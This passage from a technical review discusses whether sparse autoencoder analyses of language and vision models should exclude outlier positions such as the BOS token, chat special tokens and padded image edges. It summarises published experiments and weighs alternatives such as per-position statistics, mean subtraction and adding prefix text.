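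An entry counted as tracking position if its rank correlation with a measure of position exceeded 0.4 in absolute value. Entries tracking sentences and paragraphs occurred mainly before layer 10, while those tracking distance from the start of the text occurred throughout the model. The BOS token is unlikely to explain this, because one position in 1,024 has almost no effect on a rank correlation.

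Sun, Stolfo and colleagues argue that the model needs this information, for example to predict when a sentence will end. The paragraph entries also did not respond to line breaks inserted only for formatting, which suggests that they track real paragraphs. If so, these entries describe something the model does, and a researcher who removes all positional variation would lose them.

### Information in the excluded tokens

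Leaving a vector out of a sample loses little information about the inputs if the vector is the same for all of them. Sun and colleagues found that this is nearly true of tokens with massive activations. When a head attends to such a token, it adds a fixed vector to its output, multiplied by the attention weight. That weight can still vary with the text, so the token can be important to the model's response even though its own vector contains almost no information about the text.

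Zhu and colleagues measured how much the BOS token's vector varies between inputs in two vision-language models. They divided the average distance of the vectors from their mean by the length of that mean:

D = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖ / ‖x̄‖

Here xᵢ is the BOS vector for input i, x̄ is the mean over all inputs, and N is the number of inputs. In the unaltered models, D was close to zero. This supports the view that the token acts as a fixed bias and means excluding the BOS vector loses very little information about the image or question.

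Zhu and colleagues tested what the BOS token contained after they let it attend to the whole prompt in one layer. They tried to match the altered token to the right prompt among 500 by comparing its vector with the average vector of the other tokens in each prompt. The closest match was correct up to 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% for guessing.

The altered token also improved results on text. With it, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 60.9% accuracy on four tasks, compared with 57.3% for the best alternative method, although the model's attention to the BOS token fell by only two percentage points. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention to the token fell by 52 points, but average accuracy was only 1.4 points higher than with the best alternative. The size of the drop in attention therefore does not explain the gains.

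Special tokens later in a chat can attend to everything before them, so their vectors may contain information that the first token's cannot. A rule that drops all special tokens ignores this difference. Li, Ye and colleagues tested whether SAE entries associated with special tokens affect a model's answers. They used 1,000 instructions to find the most active entry for each special token, added that entry's direction to the residual stream at different strengths, and examined the model's answers to ten other questions.

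In the examples Li, Ye and colleagues describe, strengths of 15 to 50 made the answers more relevant and engaging. Strengths above 100 made the model repeat itself or switch languages. They conclude that these entries probably encode aspects of the model's reasoning.

The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. Ten questions are too few to measure an average improvement, and a direction can change the output without containing information about the prompt. A stronger test would steer at the same strength with entries for ordinary words and have judges score the answers without knowing which entry was used.

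The activation strengths in the same study suggest another explanation. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one entry had an average strength of 39.9 at the marker that opens a turn and 37.2 at the word "user", which the researchers count as a special token. The next strongest entries reached only 5.4 and 4.8. An entry this strong at two different tokens may represent the extreme vector near the start of the prompt rather than the meaning of either token. At the marker that closes a turn, no entry dominated, and the two strongest averaged 4.5 and 3.7.

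The closing marker is therefore a better place to look for information about the conversation. Researchers could measure this directly by applying Zhu and colleagues' matching test to closing markers in unaltered chat models.

### Alternatives to exclusion

The easiest alternative is to report results both with and without the suspect positions, as *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* does for the first token. The comparison shows how much those positions matter and takes almost no extra computation. However, it covers only the positions a researcher already suspects. In the museum example, leaving out "The" lowers the mean length from 392 to 345, which could give the false impression that outliers hardly matter.

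Calculating the statistic separately at each position can reveal unexpected outliers. Chughtai and Lau did this by averaging each SAE entry's activation over all tokens at a given position. However, each estimate then uses a smaller sample. A million vectors from texts of 1,024 tokens provide about 980 per position, so if the vectors are independent and have equal variance, the standard error of each position's mean is 32 times that of the pooled mean. Late positions also occur only in long texts, which may differ in content from short ones.

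Subtracting the mean vector at each position keeps every token in the sample. Zhu and colleagues did this for the BOS token before their matching test. The subtraction works well when the extreme vector is nearly constant, but even a 1% variation in a vector of length 1,000 leaves a remainder of length 10, which is the length of an ordinary word's vector in the museum example.

Subtracting the mean at each position can do harm when the outlier's position varies. Suppose one text in 20 has a period at position 5 with an extreme activation vector of length 800, and the ordinary vectors at that position average to zero. The mean there is then a vector of length 40. Subtracting it shortens the extreme vector only to 760 and adds a component of length 40 to every ordinary vector.

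For images, researchers can change the padding or the image size. Alsallakh, Wang and colleagues recommend both, based on the mirror-padding and 225-pixel experiments described earlier. These changes test the cause directly, but they usually require retraining the network, which produces a different network from the one under study. An easier test, which follows from the same reasoning, is to crop a large photograph twice, so that the same object is near the edge in one crop and near the centre in the other. The object's surroundings also change between crops, so the test needs many photographs.

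The equivalent for text is to put other text in front of a passage, which moves its first word away from position 0. An experiment by Li, Ye and colleagues shows a possible drawback. They placed 512 unrelated tokens before each conversation and measured the signal-to-noise ratio of the SAE's training updates, which is higher when the updates agree more closely. After ten training steps, the ratio for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.22 with the unrelated tokens and 0.50 without them. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.24 with them and 0.45 without. They report this ratio only for the first 100 steps, so it does not show how much the finished SAEs would differ, but it suggests that unrelated text affects the activations of the tokens after it.

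Running the network on blank images, as in the zero-image tests described earlier, gives a baseline without retraining. Alsallakh, Wang and colleagues also suggest averaging over several random images. The baseline shows where padding has an effect but not how large the effect is in a photograph, because the network is nonlinear. For the same reason, subtracting the baseline from a photograph's feature maps would not reliably remove the artifact.

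Using the same exclusion rule in training and evaluation keeps the scores comparable, whichever positions it excludes. Lieberum and colleagues did this for the Gemma Scope base models. The scores do not cover the excluded tokens, however. When an SAE's reconstructions replace a model's activations, it seems safest to keep the original vectors at the excluded positions, because the SAE was not trained to reconstruct them.
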